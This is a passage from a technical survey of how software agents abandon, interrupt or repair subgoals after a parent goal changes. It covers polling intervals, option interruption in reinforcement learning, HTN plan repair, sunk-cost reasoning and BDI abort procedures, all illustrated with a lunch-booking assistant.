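where τᵢ is a threshold set separately for each feature. Suppose the assistant's threshold for price is a saving of £50. If a rival caterer quotes £80 less, the assistant reopens its choice of caterer. The rival's food may be worse, but the assistant can weigh that when it deliberates.

Nobody yet knows how well this works in practice, and Cariani calls for simulations to compare it with other policies. It also handles cancelled parent goals poorly, because it reopens a decision only when a rival option looks better. Moving the meeting to video doesn't produce a better caterer, so the agent wouldn't reconsider the order. A designer could count "order nothing" as a rival, but ordering nothing was always cheaper, so a price threshold low enough to reopen the decision after the move would also have reopened it before. The designer could instead add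 "serves a current goal" to the list of features. The agent would then rely on its recorded reason for the order, which it could check directly without looking for a rival.

### How long to wait between checks

If the agent has to poll the parent goal, meaning check it for changes, the best interval between checks depends on three quantities. As an invented example, suppose that a check uses 2 units of resources, the parent goal changes with probability 0.01 at each step, and each step of stale work wastes 1 unit.

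An agent that checks every n steps spends 2/n per step on checking. A change can come at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for about n/2 steps. Stale work therefore costs about 0.01 × n/2 = 0.005n per step, and the total is

```
cost per step ≈ 2/n + 0.005n
```

| Steps between checks (n) | Checking | Stale work | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.005 | 2.005 |
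| 5 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The total is lowest at n = 20, where its two parts are equal. In general, if a check uses c, the parent goal changes with probability p per step and a stale step wastes w, the best interval is about √(2c/pw). This approximation holds as long as a change between two checks is fairly unlikely. Because of the square root, a parent goal that is four times as likely to change should be checked only twice as often. The designer's estimates can be rough, since any interval from 10 to 40 steps keeps the total within 25% of the minimum, whereas checking at every step raises it to ten times the minimum.

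### Being told instead of looking

The agent doesn't need to poll if something reliably notifies it when the parent goal changes. Suppose reading a notification also takes 2 units. The agent does this only when a change occurs, so the average overhead is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 units per step, a tenth of the lowest that polling can achieve at any interval. Delay reduces this advantage. If the agent takes five steps to receive the message and act on it, stale work adds 0.05 units per step, bringing the total to 0.07.

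An agent that relies on notifications should still poll the parent goal if messages can be lost, because a single lost message would otherwise leave it working on a stale subgoal until the task ended. If one notification in ten never arrives, the agent misses a change with probability 0.001 per step. By the same formula, it should then check the parent goal about every 63 steps, at a total cost of roughly 0.08 per step.

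Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. An assistant that gets an alert whenever anyone edits the calendar entry, even to correct a spelling mistake, might have to read one every ten steps. That overhead is 0.2 per step, the same as polling at the best interval. The alert has to be tied to the facts the subgoal depends on, as in the rationale-based monitoring that Wray and Laird discuss. Schut and Wooldridge point out that choosing those facts depends heavily on the domain. There will also be changes that no one sends an alert about, such as the canteen starting to supply the food.

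An agent can combine the two methods by monitoring with a process that takes little compute and starting one that takes more when necessary. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (2000), in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, built such a system for Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from two rooms in a factory and takes them to a laboratory. A navigation program runs every 100 milliseconds and rates the adequacy of the current route from 0 to 1. A separate BDI program runs every two seconds and decides which room to visit.

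When Milou found the door to room A closed, the rating fell to 0. The navigation program found another way in, through a cluttered corridor, but rated it only 0.2. The BDI program detected the drop, reconsidered and sent Milou to room B first. Parsons and colleagues report one simulated run, which demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much deliberation it saves. The warning in this example travelled up the hierarchy, from the route to the goal it served. To detect a cancelled parent, the lightweight process would instead have to monitor the parent goal and send its warning down.

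The calculation above ignores that some steps waste more than others. Filling in the caterer's form wastes little if the lunch is already off, but submitting it might commit the organiser to £300. If a check costs the equivalent of £2, it is worth making before submission when the chance of an unnoticed cancellation exceeds 2/300, or about 0.7%. With a 0.01 probability of cancellation per step, the chance exceeds that threshold just one step after the last check. The assistant should therefore check immediately before it submits the order, whatever interval it uses for the rest of the work.

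## Interrupting a learned skill before it finishes

Checking once more before placing the caterer's order helps only if the assistant can still stop. Suppose it has learned "order food" as one skill that runs from the menu to the confirmation page. If the level above has to wait for the skill to end, it can't react to the move to video until the order has gone through. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem closely because their standard model of a skill, the option, includes a rule for when the skill ends.

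### How an option runs

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use opening a door to illustrate the three parts of an option: the initiation set I, the policy π and the termination function β. The option can start wherever there is a door. The agent follows the policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. After each action, the agent reaches a state s and ends the option with probability β(s). Otherwise, it takes another action from π. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step. An option can also time out, but then its termination rule has to depend on what has happened since the option started as well as on the current state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists other termination rules, including learned durations, thresholds and triggering events.

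In call-and-return execution, a higher-level policy, μ, chooses an option, which runs until it ends, and then μ chooses again. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, this is the most widely used way to run options. It saves computation because one high-level decision covers many steps, but the agent can't switch options partway through, even if the current one has stopped being useful.

The option's own termination function often can't stop it when the parent goal changes, because the function has no information about that goal. Sutton and colleagues describe training an option for a subgoal such as reaching a particular hallway. The designer assigns a value to each state where the option may end, perhaps 1 for the target hallway and 0 for the other hallway and everywhere outside the room. The option ends only in those states, and the value for reaching the target hallway stays the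 same even if going there no longer serves the parent goal.

### The interruption rule

To decide whether to stop early, the agent can compare two values. Q(s, o) is the total reward it expects if it continues option o from state s until the option ends and then chooses by μ. Rewards further in the future may count for less. V(s) is what it expects if it chooses afresh now, which is the average of Q over the options that μ might pick:

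```
V(s) = Σ μ(s, q) · Q(s, q)      (summed over the options q available in s)

interrupt o in s when Q(s, o) < V(s)
```

Sutton and colleagues prove that this rule never makes the agent worse off. For each option, define a shortened version that also ends in some or all of the states where Q(s, o) < V(s) but is otherwise identical. Let μ′ choose among the shortened options as μ chooses among the originals. The expected reward under μ′ is then at least as high as under μ from every state, and strictly higher from any state where the agent might reach an interruption.

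The proof starts with an agent that runs one shortened option and then goes back to μ and the original options. If it never reaches an interruption, nothing has changed. If it does reach one, in state s′, the original option would have ended there anyway with probability β(s′), which is worth V(s′), and otherwise would have continued, which is worth Q(s′, o). On average the original was therefore worth

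```
β(s′) · V(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o)
```

This can't exceed V(s′), because Q(s′, o) is below V(s′). The shortened option gets V(s′), so using it once does no harm. The same argument applies to each later choice of option, so using shortened options throughout does no harm either.

An agent that has planned with options already has both values, so the rule adds only a comparison at each step. Sutton and colleagues call it a "nearly free improvement". In their first test, an agent had to cross a plane from a start to a goal in as few steps as possible. It had seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark and could start only within a certain distance of it. When the agent ran every option to its end, the best route took 600 steps. With interruption, it turned towards the next landmark as soon as that looked better, which shortened the route to 474 steps. The best route without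 options took 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps that call-and-return had added.

In the second test, the agent had to push a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at 1, and another could bring it to rest at 2 from any position beyond 0.5. Under call-and-return, the mass had to slow almost to a standstill at 1 before speeding up again, and the trip took over 200 steps. With interruption, the agent switched options while the mass was still moving, and the trip took 121 steps.

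Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, prove a similar theorem for agents that run indefinitely and try to maximise their average reward per step. They also tested agents that learned the values from experience instead of being given them. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that could use only options leading to hallways reached a higher reward rate with interruption than without.

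### When the goal itself changes

In all these tests, the agent abandons a subgoal because it has found a better way to reach the same goal. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it covers changes in the world only if the values already account for them. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Singh and colleagues) gives the example of a plane that has to observe several sites and return before it runs out of fuel. Clouds come and go over each site, and the plane gets no reward for visiting a cloudy one. The weather at every remaining site is part of the state, so a change in weather immediately changes Q and V, and the plane can turn away in mid-flight. Over 100 simulated missions, it got more reward than a plane that flew each leg to the end. Both did better than a planner that assumed the weather would not change and replanned whenever it did.

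Changing the goal is a different case if the state doesn't include the goal. For example, an agent in a corridor with positions 0 to 10 might have two options, "go to 10" and "go to 0", each of which ends only at its target. Each step gives a reward of -1. The goal is at 10, and the agent has reached position 4 on its way there when somebody moves the goal to 0. Finishing the option first would take 16 steps, six to reach 10 and ten to reach 0, while turning around immediately would take only 4.

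| Values at position 4 | Go to 10 | Go to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at 10 (old) | −6 | −14 |
| Goal at 0 (new) | −16 | −4 |

An agent that still has the old values doesn't turn. Its higher-level policy would choose "go to 10" again, so Q and V are both −6 and the rule doesn't interrupt the option. One step later the old values are −5 and −15, so the option looks even better. If the values are still out of date when the agent arrives at 10, it will stay there, because by those values it has finished.

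The agent also has to update its higher-level policy. V is an average over the options that μ would pick, so if μ always picks "go to 10", V equals Q for that option whatever the reward is, and the rule never applies. Sutton and colleagues avoid this when they work with the best policy for a set of options, since the agent can then switch to any option with a higher value than the current one. In the corridor, the current option is worth −16 and the alternative is worth −4, so the agent turns around. If it takes d more steps before it has the new values, it needs 4 + 2d steps in total, because it has to retrace each of those d steps.

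The rule can also fail when a goal is withdrawn without a replacement. If the designer sets every reward to 0, every option has value 0, so Q is never strictly below V and the agent may continue to position 10 for no reward. For the rule to stop it, moving must carry a penalty and the agent must have an option to stand still. With a penalty of 1 per step, "go to 10" has value −6 and standing still has value 0, so the rule interrupts the agent.

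### Getting new values in time

How long the agent keeps going the wrong way therefore depends on how it gets its new values. The quickest method is to make the goal an input to the value function, as in the plane example, where the weather was an input. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) used this design in a four-room maze where the goal moved every 20 episodes to one of eight places. The goal's location was an input to the values used to choose among options, but not to the options themselves. An agent like this can re-evaluate a running option as soon as it learns of the new goal, if it has been trained on goals of that kind.

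Otherwise the agent can recompute the values by planning. Because a model of an option predicts where the option will end and what reward the agent will collect on the way, much of it can stay correct when the goal changes. In the corridor, "go to 10" still takes six steps from position 4 and still ends at 10. In another four-room grid, tested by Sutton and colleagues, the agent had accurate models of eight hallway options. When the goal was in a hallway, two passes over the grid produced a complete and optimal policy. With single-step actions alone, the region with correct values grew by only one cell per pass. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent needed both options and single-step actions, and its values were close to correct everywhere after four passes.

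An agent without models has to learn the new values by trial and error, over whole episodes rather than steps. Learning this way is far too slow for an assistant halfway through an order form.

### Learning when to stop

Instead of comparing values as it acts, an agent can learn the termination function in advance. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the options' policies and termination functions together from the task's reward, with no need for a designer to specify subgoals. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, write the update for the termination function's parameters θ as follows, where J is the expected reward and γ is the discount on later rewards:

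```
∂J/∂θ = γ · E[ −∂β(s′, o)/∂θ · A(s′, o) ]
A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)
```

A is the advantage of continuing. Training lowers the probability of stopping in s′ when A is positive and raises it when A is negative. Harb and colleagues point out that the interruption rule makes the same comparison, stopping the option when A is below zero. When the goal changes, an agent that follows the interruption rule stops the option as soon as its new values make A negative. A learned β stores the results of old comparisons, so an agent that relies on it won't stop the option, even with correct new values, until further training has changed β.

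Learned options also tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, which leaves the agent with no useful hierarchy. One reason is that the task's reward doesn't favour long options. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes, an agent can solve any such task optimally with single actions. Inaccurate value estimates make the shrinking worse. Harutyunyan and colleagues observe that these errors often make another option look better during training, and each time this happens the update makes stopping more likely.

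The update also never makes any option longer if μ always picks the option with the highest value. V then equals that value, so A is zero for the best option and negative for all the others.

An agent that used only one-step options could drop stale subgoals quickly, but it would lose much of the benefit of the hierarchy. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off. Agents learn faster with long options, but reach better solutions when imperfect options end more often. The paper's algorithm lets an agent run long options during training while learning the values for options that stop sooner.

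Agents can get a similar benefit from interruption when their options are fixed. Sutton and colleagues point out that even if the agent switches options at every step, planning with long options may have helped it find the values much faster. Interruption is dangerous when the agent is still learning its options and has no reason to continue any of them.

### Ways to stop options from collapsing

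Harb and colleagues give the agent a reason to continue an option by charging it a deliberation cost, η, whenever an option ends. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the cost averages (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ at 0.99, a one-step option incurs η every step, while an option that continues with probability 0.9 incurs about 0.11η. In the termination update, the current option's advantage, A, becomes A + η, so an alternative has to beat the current option by more than η before training favours stopping.

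The margin also delays the response to a new goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor has the new values but turns only if this saves more than 5 steps. At position 4, turning saves 12 steps, so it turns. If it had reached position 8, turning would save only 4, so it would continue to 10 first.

Choosing the deliberation cost η is difficult. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that, even with this cost, the learned options tended to stop either at every step or never. An option that never stops is the worst case for an agent whose goal has changed. Another approach makes the cost higher for options that have run for less time. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) object in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* that an option's duration doesn't show whether it is still worth running, and that such a cost can favour long options that the agent should have dropped.

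They set the cost from the options' values instead:

```
cost(s, o) = max( 0, Q(s, o) − Q(s, best other option) )
```

Stopping carries a large penalty while the current option is clearly the best and no penalty once another is at least as good. The agent can't learn this penalty by maximising its reward, because the penalty only reduces the total reward and training would push it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the penalty separately to match the gap in value between the options. They tested the method in Pinball, a simulated task with obstacles and a target, and moved the target after 250 episodes. In the first ten episodes after the move, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty.

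This is good evidence that the method helps an agent relearn, but weaker evidence that it helps an agent abandon a subgoal. The target moved between episodes, when no option was under way. Just after a goal changes, the cost could even discourage the agent from stopping an outdated option, because it is calculated from values learned for the old goal. In the corridor, "go to 10" is worth 8 more than "go to 0" under those values, so the agent would incur a cost of 8 for stopping the option it ought to stop. Ammoura and colleagues also leave open whether the cost and the values always converge when the agent learns both together.

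A simpler remedy is to allow interruptions only every k steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes k as a control that ranges from constant reconsideration, when k is 1, to call-and-return, when k is the option's full length. Choosing k resembles choosing between cautious and bold agents in the Tileworld. The agent waits at most k steps before the next check, but the check helps only if the agent's values are up to date.

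The termination critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues trains each option's stopping rule without using the task's reward. The rule is trained to make the option end in a small, predictable set of states, while the option's policy still learns from the reward. In the four-room maze with moving goals, the options ended in compact regions and the agent learned faster than one with a deliberation cost. Because the stopping rule is not meant to reflect the goal, the level above has to interrupt the option when the parent goal is withdrawn.

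### Managers that keep issuing subgoals

Some hierarchies avoid having to decide when a skill should end by running each one for a fixed number of steps. A manager picks a subgoal, a worker pursues it for that long, and the manager picks another. One example in *Discovering Temporal Structure* is Relay Policy Learning, which trains both levels on recorded demonstrations. The worker learns to reach states up to 30 steps ahead, and the manager learns to choose such states on the way to targets up to 260 steps away. When the system runs, the manager issues a new subgoal every 30 steps.

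Issuing a new subgoal every 30 steps limits how long the worker can pursue an outdated one. If the final goal can change at any point in the cycle, the worker pursues the old subgoal for about 15 more steps on average and never for more than 30. There is also no termination function that could collapse. But the limit holds only if the manager receives the new goal as an input. Otherwise, the manager will keep issuing subgoals for the old goal.

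Many recent systems shorten the interval to a single step. According to *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hierarchical methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data typically choose the option again at every step, given the current state and goal. The agent is therefore not committed to an option beyond the current step and needs no stopping rule. The hierarchy still helps because the worker only has to reach a nearby subgoal and the manager can plan in larger increments. In the corridor, such an agent would turn around on the step after it received the new goal, if its training had prepared it for that goal.

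Choosing at every step is practical when the manager is a small network, but it takes a lot of computation when the manager is a large language model that reasons at length, so designers tend to go back to waiting for the skill to end. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent in which a language model plans a series of short subgoals and passes each one to a learned controller. The controller stops when it reaches the subgoal, runs out of steps or receives an error from the environment. None of these conditions applies when the player simply no longer wants the item the controller is trying to get, so unless the designer adds a separate signal, the controller may keep working until its step limit.

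An agent that interrupts an option needs something else it can do from its current state. V(s) averages only over options that can start in s, and an option's initiation set may exclude the state in which an interruption leaves the agent. Most work on learned termination assumes that every option can start anywhere. This assumption is harmless in the corridor, where the agent can turn around at any position. The moving mass could change options mid-course only because its second controller could take over while the mass was still moving.

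## Deciding which subgoals survive the new plan

An agent that has interrupted its current skill still has a plan for the old goal. The lunch assistant has a room booking, a food order, name cards to print and a guest list, and it must work out which of these belong in a plan for a video call. Researchers who build hierarchical task network (HTN) planners study a closely related problem called plan repair, but most of their recent algorithms handle unexpected events in the world and keep the goal fixed.

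### From a task to a list of actions

An HTN planner splits tasks into subtasks, using rules called methods, until only executable actions are left. When it replaces a task, anything that had to happen before or after that task must happen before or after all of its subtasks. The remaining actions form a plan if they can run in an order that satisfies these constraints, with each action's preconditions true when it runs.

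Suppose "order food" breaks down into emailing the guests about their diets, choosing a menu and submitting the order, while "confirm the guest list" breaks down into emailing the guests about attendance and recording their replies. If the planner uses a single action called "email the guests" for both emails, that action appears twice in the finished list, with no record of which task each one belongs to. If the lunch is then cancelled, the assistant can't tell which email to drop.

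Reconstructing the tree afterwards can be hard. Höller, Bercher and colleagues note in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* that even deciding whether a hierarchy could have produced a given list of actions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which compares ways to revise travel itineraries after a disruption, has to rebuild a tree from each itinerary before running a hierarchical repair algorithm. An agent avoids this work if it saves the tree when it first makes the plan.

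### What planning from scratch forgets

An agent that replans discards the old plan and makes a new one from its current situation, while one that repairs its plan changes only the part it has not yet carried out. Replanning is simpler, but it can lose obligations the agent took on under the old plan.

Höller and colleagues give the example of a car crossing a city centre where drivers owe a toll for each stretch of road and pay on leaving. The hierarchy adds one payment to the plan for each stretch. The original plan has three stretches and three payments. After the first stretch, the driver finds the next road closed, and the planner starts again from there. The new route has three more stretches, so the new plan also has three payments. The driver therefore uses four stretches but pays for three, because the payment for the first stretch was only in the discarded plan.

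A planner could overlook the room booking in the same way. If it starts afresh with "hold a video call", it will find a good plan that doesn't release the room, because the call doesn't require that. Chowdhury's restarting agent always answered the new request correctly, but a correct answer can still leave an old booking in place.

### Plan stability and its limits

Repair also tends to keep the new plan close to the old one, a property that Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, call stability. They measure it by a distance:

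```
distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan
```

A new plan is more stable the smaller its distance from the old plan. Fox and colleagues found that their repair method produced more stable plans than replanning did, and could produce them more efficiently.

Stability matters most once the agent has made bookings or other people have planned around its actions. Counting actions is only a rough guide to how much a change will disrupt those arrangements. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) gives an example in which one delivery agent intends to take a package to a city by van, and a second agent expects to drive that van on to a village that trucks can't reach. The first agent then loses its driver, and the van ends up in the wrong place. If the agent fetches the van with a new driver, its new plan is at a distance of 14 from the old one. If it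 uses a truck instead, the distance is only 10, but the second agent finds no van and loses 368 units of time. The paper proposes a measure that also compares the objects in the two plans, such as vehicles and drivers, and this measure ranks the van plan as closer.

A more basic problem with minimising the distance from the old plan is that, when the goal changes, it can preserve subgoals that no longer have a purpose. If each of the four lunch subgoals counts as one action, a sensible plan for the video call keeps the guest list, drops the other three and adds "send the link", which puts it at a distance of 4 from the old plan. A plan that keeps all four and adds "send the link" has a distance of only 1, and the call still takes place. A planner that minimised this distance would therefore choose the second plan and still have lunch delivered, although the guests are now meeting by video.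 *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method that guarantees a plan at the minimum distance from the old one, which is useful when every part of the old plan still has a purpose. After a change of goal, the agent should first remove the stale parts and then look for a way to carry out the rest that stays close to the old plan.

### Repair after a surprise

The method of Höller and colleagues turns a repair problem into an ordinary planning problem:

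1. Make a copy of each action that the agent has already carried out, and add preconditions that force the copies to run in their original order.
2. Add the surprise, such as a closed road, to the effects of the last copy.
3. Prevent every ordinary action from running until the last copy has run.
4. Wherever a method uses one of the executed actions, let the planner use either the original or its copy.

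Any standard HTN planner can then solve the new problem from the original starting point. Every solution begins with the actions the agent has already taken, and the hierarchy still has to account for them. In the toll example, the repaired plan therefore includes all four payments.

*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFixer, which changes less of the plan. While planning, SHOPFixer stores causal links, each connecting an action that makes a fact true to a later task that needs that fact. If an unexpected event makes the fact false, SHOPFixer finds the first remaining task that needed it and replans from that task's parent. If it finds no solution there, it moves further up the tree, but it never changes the actions already carried out. For example, if the caterer's website went down, SHOPFixer could return to "order food" and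 choose another caterer.

Goldman and colleagues tested SHOPFixer on three standard sets of problems: filling factory orders (Openstacks), exploring Mars (Rovers) and scheduling observations from space (Satellite). They gave each problem ten random disturbances, each of which broke something later in the plan. Repair took substantially less time than replanning and kept the plans closer to the originals.

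Höller and colleagues did not test their transformation experimentally, but Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) built a version of it and compared it with SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*. IPyHOPPER does not use causal links. It repairs the smallest subtree around a failed action, simulates the rest of the plan, and repairs again if another action fails. The researchers applied 50 random disturbances to each problem and allowed 300 seconds per attempt.

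| Problem set | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (20 problems) | Repaired all | Repaired all | Repaired 60–85% |
| Rovers (20 problems) | 35 failures | 97 failures | 99 failures |
| Openstacks (30 problems) | Repaired all | Ran out of time on some | Repaired all |

The transformation failed on Satellite because of its strict definition of a repair. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at a target. The obvious repair is to calibrate it again, but the hierarchy always follows a calibration with an observation, so it can't generate a plan with two calibrations in a row. The other two algorithms treat the preparation as a failed task and repeat it. An agent that must account for every toll needs the stricter definition, but an agent that only needs a working instrument is better off with the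 looser one.

As described in these papers, none of the three algorithms handles a changed task. Goldman and colleagues left out goal changes because they had no good way to measure the size of a change and because PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, supports such changes poorly. Höller and colleagues require the repaired plan to carry out the original task. Zaidins and colleagues define repair for all three algorithms as a response to an unexpected state.

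Because of this limitation, SHOPFixer would leave the lunch order in the plan after the move to video. The caterer is still open and the payment card still works, so SHOPFixer would find no broken precondition. Giving the transformation a new task wouldn't help either, because every solution has to begin with the actions already carried out, including the room booking. If the hierarchy has no method for a video call that includes booking a room, the planner will find no solution.

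### Repair after a change of goal

An older system, PRIAR, does handle changed goals. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, have it record which part of the plan supplies each result and which part needs it. When the problem changes, PRIAR marks goals that appear only in the new version as "extra" and goals that appear only in the old version as "unnecessary". For each unnecessary goal, it then prunes the plan:

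1. Delete the record that some part of the plan supplied this goal.
2. If that part supplies nothing else that the plan needs, find the largest branch around it that also supplies nothing else, and remove the whole branch.
3. Treat everything the removed branch needed from elsewhere as unnecessary too, and repeat.

For each extra goal, PRIAR adds a new task and passes it to the ordinary planner. In the lunch example, PRIAR would remove the food order and then the email about diets, which was needed only for the order. It would keep the guest list, because the video call needs it.

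Kambhampati and Hendler ran about 80 sets of trials in which PRIAR adapted stored plans to new block-stacking problems. This saved 30% to 98% of the time needed to plan from scratch, with an average of 79%. The trials measured planning time, and block stacking involves no bookings or cancellation fees. Pruning removes steps from the plan but doesn't undo actions already taken, so the assistant would still have to cancel the room booking.

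PRIAR can also keep too much of the old plan. Kambhampati and Hendler describe a plan to take a flight and read a newspaper, in which the agent buys the paper at the airport. If the agent no longer needs to fly, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport because the agent still needs the paper, even though buying it nearer home would be better. Kambhampati and Hendler suggest comparing the importance of the lost purpose with that of the remaining one, but PRIAR doesn't do this.

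### A procedure for each subgoal

The assistant can combine PRIAR's pruning with the separate entry it keeps for each parent of a subgoal. Once it has a plan for the new goal, it goes through the old subgoals like this:

```
for each subgoal g below the changed goal, from the top down:
    delete every entry whose parent or beliefs no longer hold
    if an entry is left:                keep g
    else if the new plan needs g:       reattach g to its new parent
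    else if g is unfinished:            drop g if stopping costs less than finishing
    else:                               reverse g if that is worth more than it costs
```

The assistant has to check every subgoal separately, even those under a branch it has just dropped, or it would lose the guest list along with the lunch. Before it keeps a subgoal for a minor purpose, it should check whether it could serve that purpose with fewer resources, as with the newspaper.

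Reattaching a subgoal means adding an entry for its new parent and changing any details that no longer fit. Suppose six guests have poor internet at home and will join the video call from the office. The new plan then needs a room, so the assistant can attach the existing booking to the call. If it released the room and tried to book it again, someone else might take it first.

Now suppose that everyone will join from home, and that the organiser's message arrives only after the assistant has placed the food order. The office charges £60 for the room but refunds the money if the assistant releases it by the day before. The procedure gives these results, whatever order the assistant then carries them out in:

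| Subgoal | Progress | Still needed by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest list | 12 of 20 replies | Getting the right people to talk | Keep |
| Room | Booked | Nothing | Reverse: release it and recover £60 |
| Food | Ordered, not delivered | Nothing | Compare the costs |
| Name cards | Not started | Nothing | Drop |

### Money spent and money still to pay

The food order costs £300, and the assistant has already paid £180 of it. The caterer won't refund the £180 and charges a further £40 for cancelling.

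| | Finish the order | Cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Already paid | £180 | £180 |
| Still to pay | £120 | £40 |
| Total | £300 | £220 |

If nobody will eat the food, the assistant should cancel and save £80. The £180 is a sunk cost, which the organiser has lost whatever the assistant does, so it should not affect the decision. If the assistant counted it as a loss caused by cancelling, it would compare £220 for cancelling with £120 for finishing, and wrongly finish the order.

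The £40 fee does count, because the organiser pays it only if the assistant cancels. In general, the assistant should stop unfinished work when

```
cost of stopping < cost of finishing − value of the finished result
```

The cost of stopping includes any clean-up as well as the fee. On the morning of the lunch, the caterer might charge the full £120 balance to cancel. Stopping and finishing would then cost the same, so if colleagues in the building would eat the food, the assistant should let it arrive and record feeding them as the new reason for the order. An assistant that ignored the fee would cancel and pay £120 without getting any food.

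The organiser might also change the meeting back. Suppose the lunch returns with probability r, and a replacement order would cost another £300. Cancelling then costs £40 + £300r on average, while finishing the order costs £120 either way. If nobody would eat the food unless the lunch returns, cancelling is cheaper as long as r is below about 27%. Above that, the assistant should keep the order, or ask the organiser how firm the decision is before paying the fee.

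## Cancelling subgoals in order and cleaning up

Once the assistant has decided to give up the food order, deleting it from its list of goals won't stop the caterer from turning up with lunch for 20, because the deletion changes only the assistant's memory. To cancel work that has already affected the world, an agent has to take further actions, often in a particular order. Thangarajah and colleagues worked out a procedure for this in BDI agents, using the example of Alice and her conference paper.

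Harland and colleagues, who later extended the procedure, distinguish *dropping* a task, which only halts it, from *aborting* a task, which may also run a clean-up procedure. The assistant can drop the name cards because it has not started them, but it needs to abort the food order.

### Clean-up as new work

Thangarajah and colleagues treat clean-up as *forward recovery*, meaning new actions that bring about a stable state and, where possible, recover resources. They reject undoing the agent's actions in reverse order because many actions have no inverse, and trying to reverse one can do harm. For example, the assistant can't unsend its order to the caterer. It can send a second message cancelling the order, but that doesn't restore the original situation because the organiser still loses money.

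In their design, the programmer can attach an abort method to any plan. The method is an ordinary program, so it can set new goals and choose how to achieve them when it runs, for instance by phoning the caterer if the website is down. It is separate from the failure method that some BDI platforms already provide. For example, the plan for getting clearance from Alice's manager has an abort method that withdraws the request, but its failure method is empty because once the manager has refused, there is no open request to withdraw.

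Thangarajah and colleagues attach abort methods to plans rather than to single actions, partly to reduce overhead and partly because programmers design each plan as a unit. An abort method therefore has to work no matter how far the plan has progressed. For example, the organiser's message may arrive before the assistant has placed the order, so the programmer has to make the abort method check that the order exists before trying to cancel it.

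Thangarajah and colleagues discuss an earlier design by Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao that attaches clean-up to goals and divides it into two kinds of goal. Stabilisation goals immediately bring the agent into a known, stable state, while compensation goals counteract the effects of earlier work. If the agent retries a failed goal and succeeds, it doesn't have to compensate for the first attempt.

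### Children before parents

The procedure has one part for plans and one for tasks, which here include goals:

```
abort plan P:
    abort every subtask of P that is still running
    wait until none is running
    run P's abort method, if it has one
    report to P's parent task that P has failed

abort task T:
    abort the plan currently running for T, if there is one
    wait until nothing below T is running
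    drop T, without trying another plan for it
```

The two parts call each other down the tree until they reach plans with nothing running below them. The agent then cleans up from the bottom up. Harland and colleagues treat single actions as indivisible, so the agent lets the current action finish, which may not be acceptable for a robot in motion.

Cleaning up the children first matters when they still need something the parent provides. Suppose the in-person plan opened a budget code for the lunch, and its abort method closes the code. If the assistant closed the code before cancelling the food order, it couldn't pay the caterer's cancellation fee. The procedure doesn't order subtasks of the same plan, so the programmer has to do that separately where order matters.

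Whether the agent aborts a plan or a task determines what it does next. When the organiser moves the lunch to video, the assistant should abort the in-person plan. The goal "hold the meeting" remains, so the assistant can choose the video plan. If the organiser calls the meeting off, the assistant should abort the goal. If it aborted only the plan, it would cancel the lunch and then start arranging an unneeded video call. In both cases the food order is a task below the aborted plan, so the assistant doesn't look for a second caterer.

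The procedure aborts only subtasks that are still running. The assistant has already booked the room, so the room subgoal is complete and its plan's abort method never runs. The abort method of the in-person plan must therefore release the room. A programmer can easily miss this, because the clean-up for a subtask belongs in its own plan's abort method while it is running and in the parent plan's abort method once it has finished.

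A goal tree also gives each subgoal only one parent, so the assistant has to move the guest list under the other goal that needs it before aborting the in-person plan. Otherwise it would abort the guest list too.

### Alice's withdrawal, step by step

When Alice learns that she can't travel and tells her assistant to abort the submission, the parts of the task have reached different stages:

| Part of the submission | State | Clean-up needed |
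|---|---|---|
| Paper number | Allocated | Tell the registry that the number is obsolete |
| Abstract | Finished | None |
| Clearance | Request sent, no reply yet | Withdraw the request |
| Paper | Half written | None, beyond ceasing to track it |
| Submission to the conference | Not started | None |

Only the clearance and the tracking of the paper are still running, in parallel. Harland and colleagues list the assistant's steps:

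1. Run the clearance plan's abort method, which tells the manager that Alice no longer needs clearance.
2. Report that the clearance plan has failed.
3. Run the default abort method of the tracking plan, which has nothing to clean up.
4. Report that the tracking plan has failed.
5. Drop the goal of obtaining clearance.
6. Drop the goal of tracking the paper.
7. Run the abort method of the overall submission plan, which cancels the paper number.
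8. Report that the submission plan has failed.
9. Drop the goal of submitting the paper.

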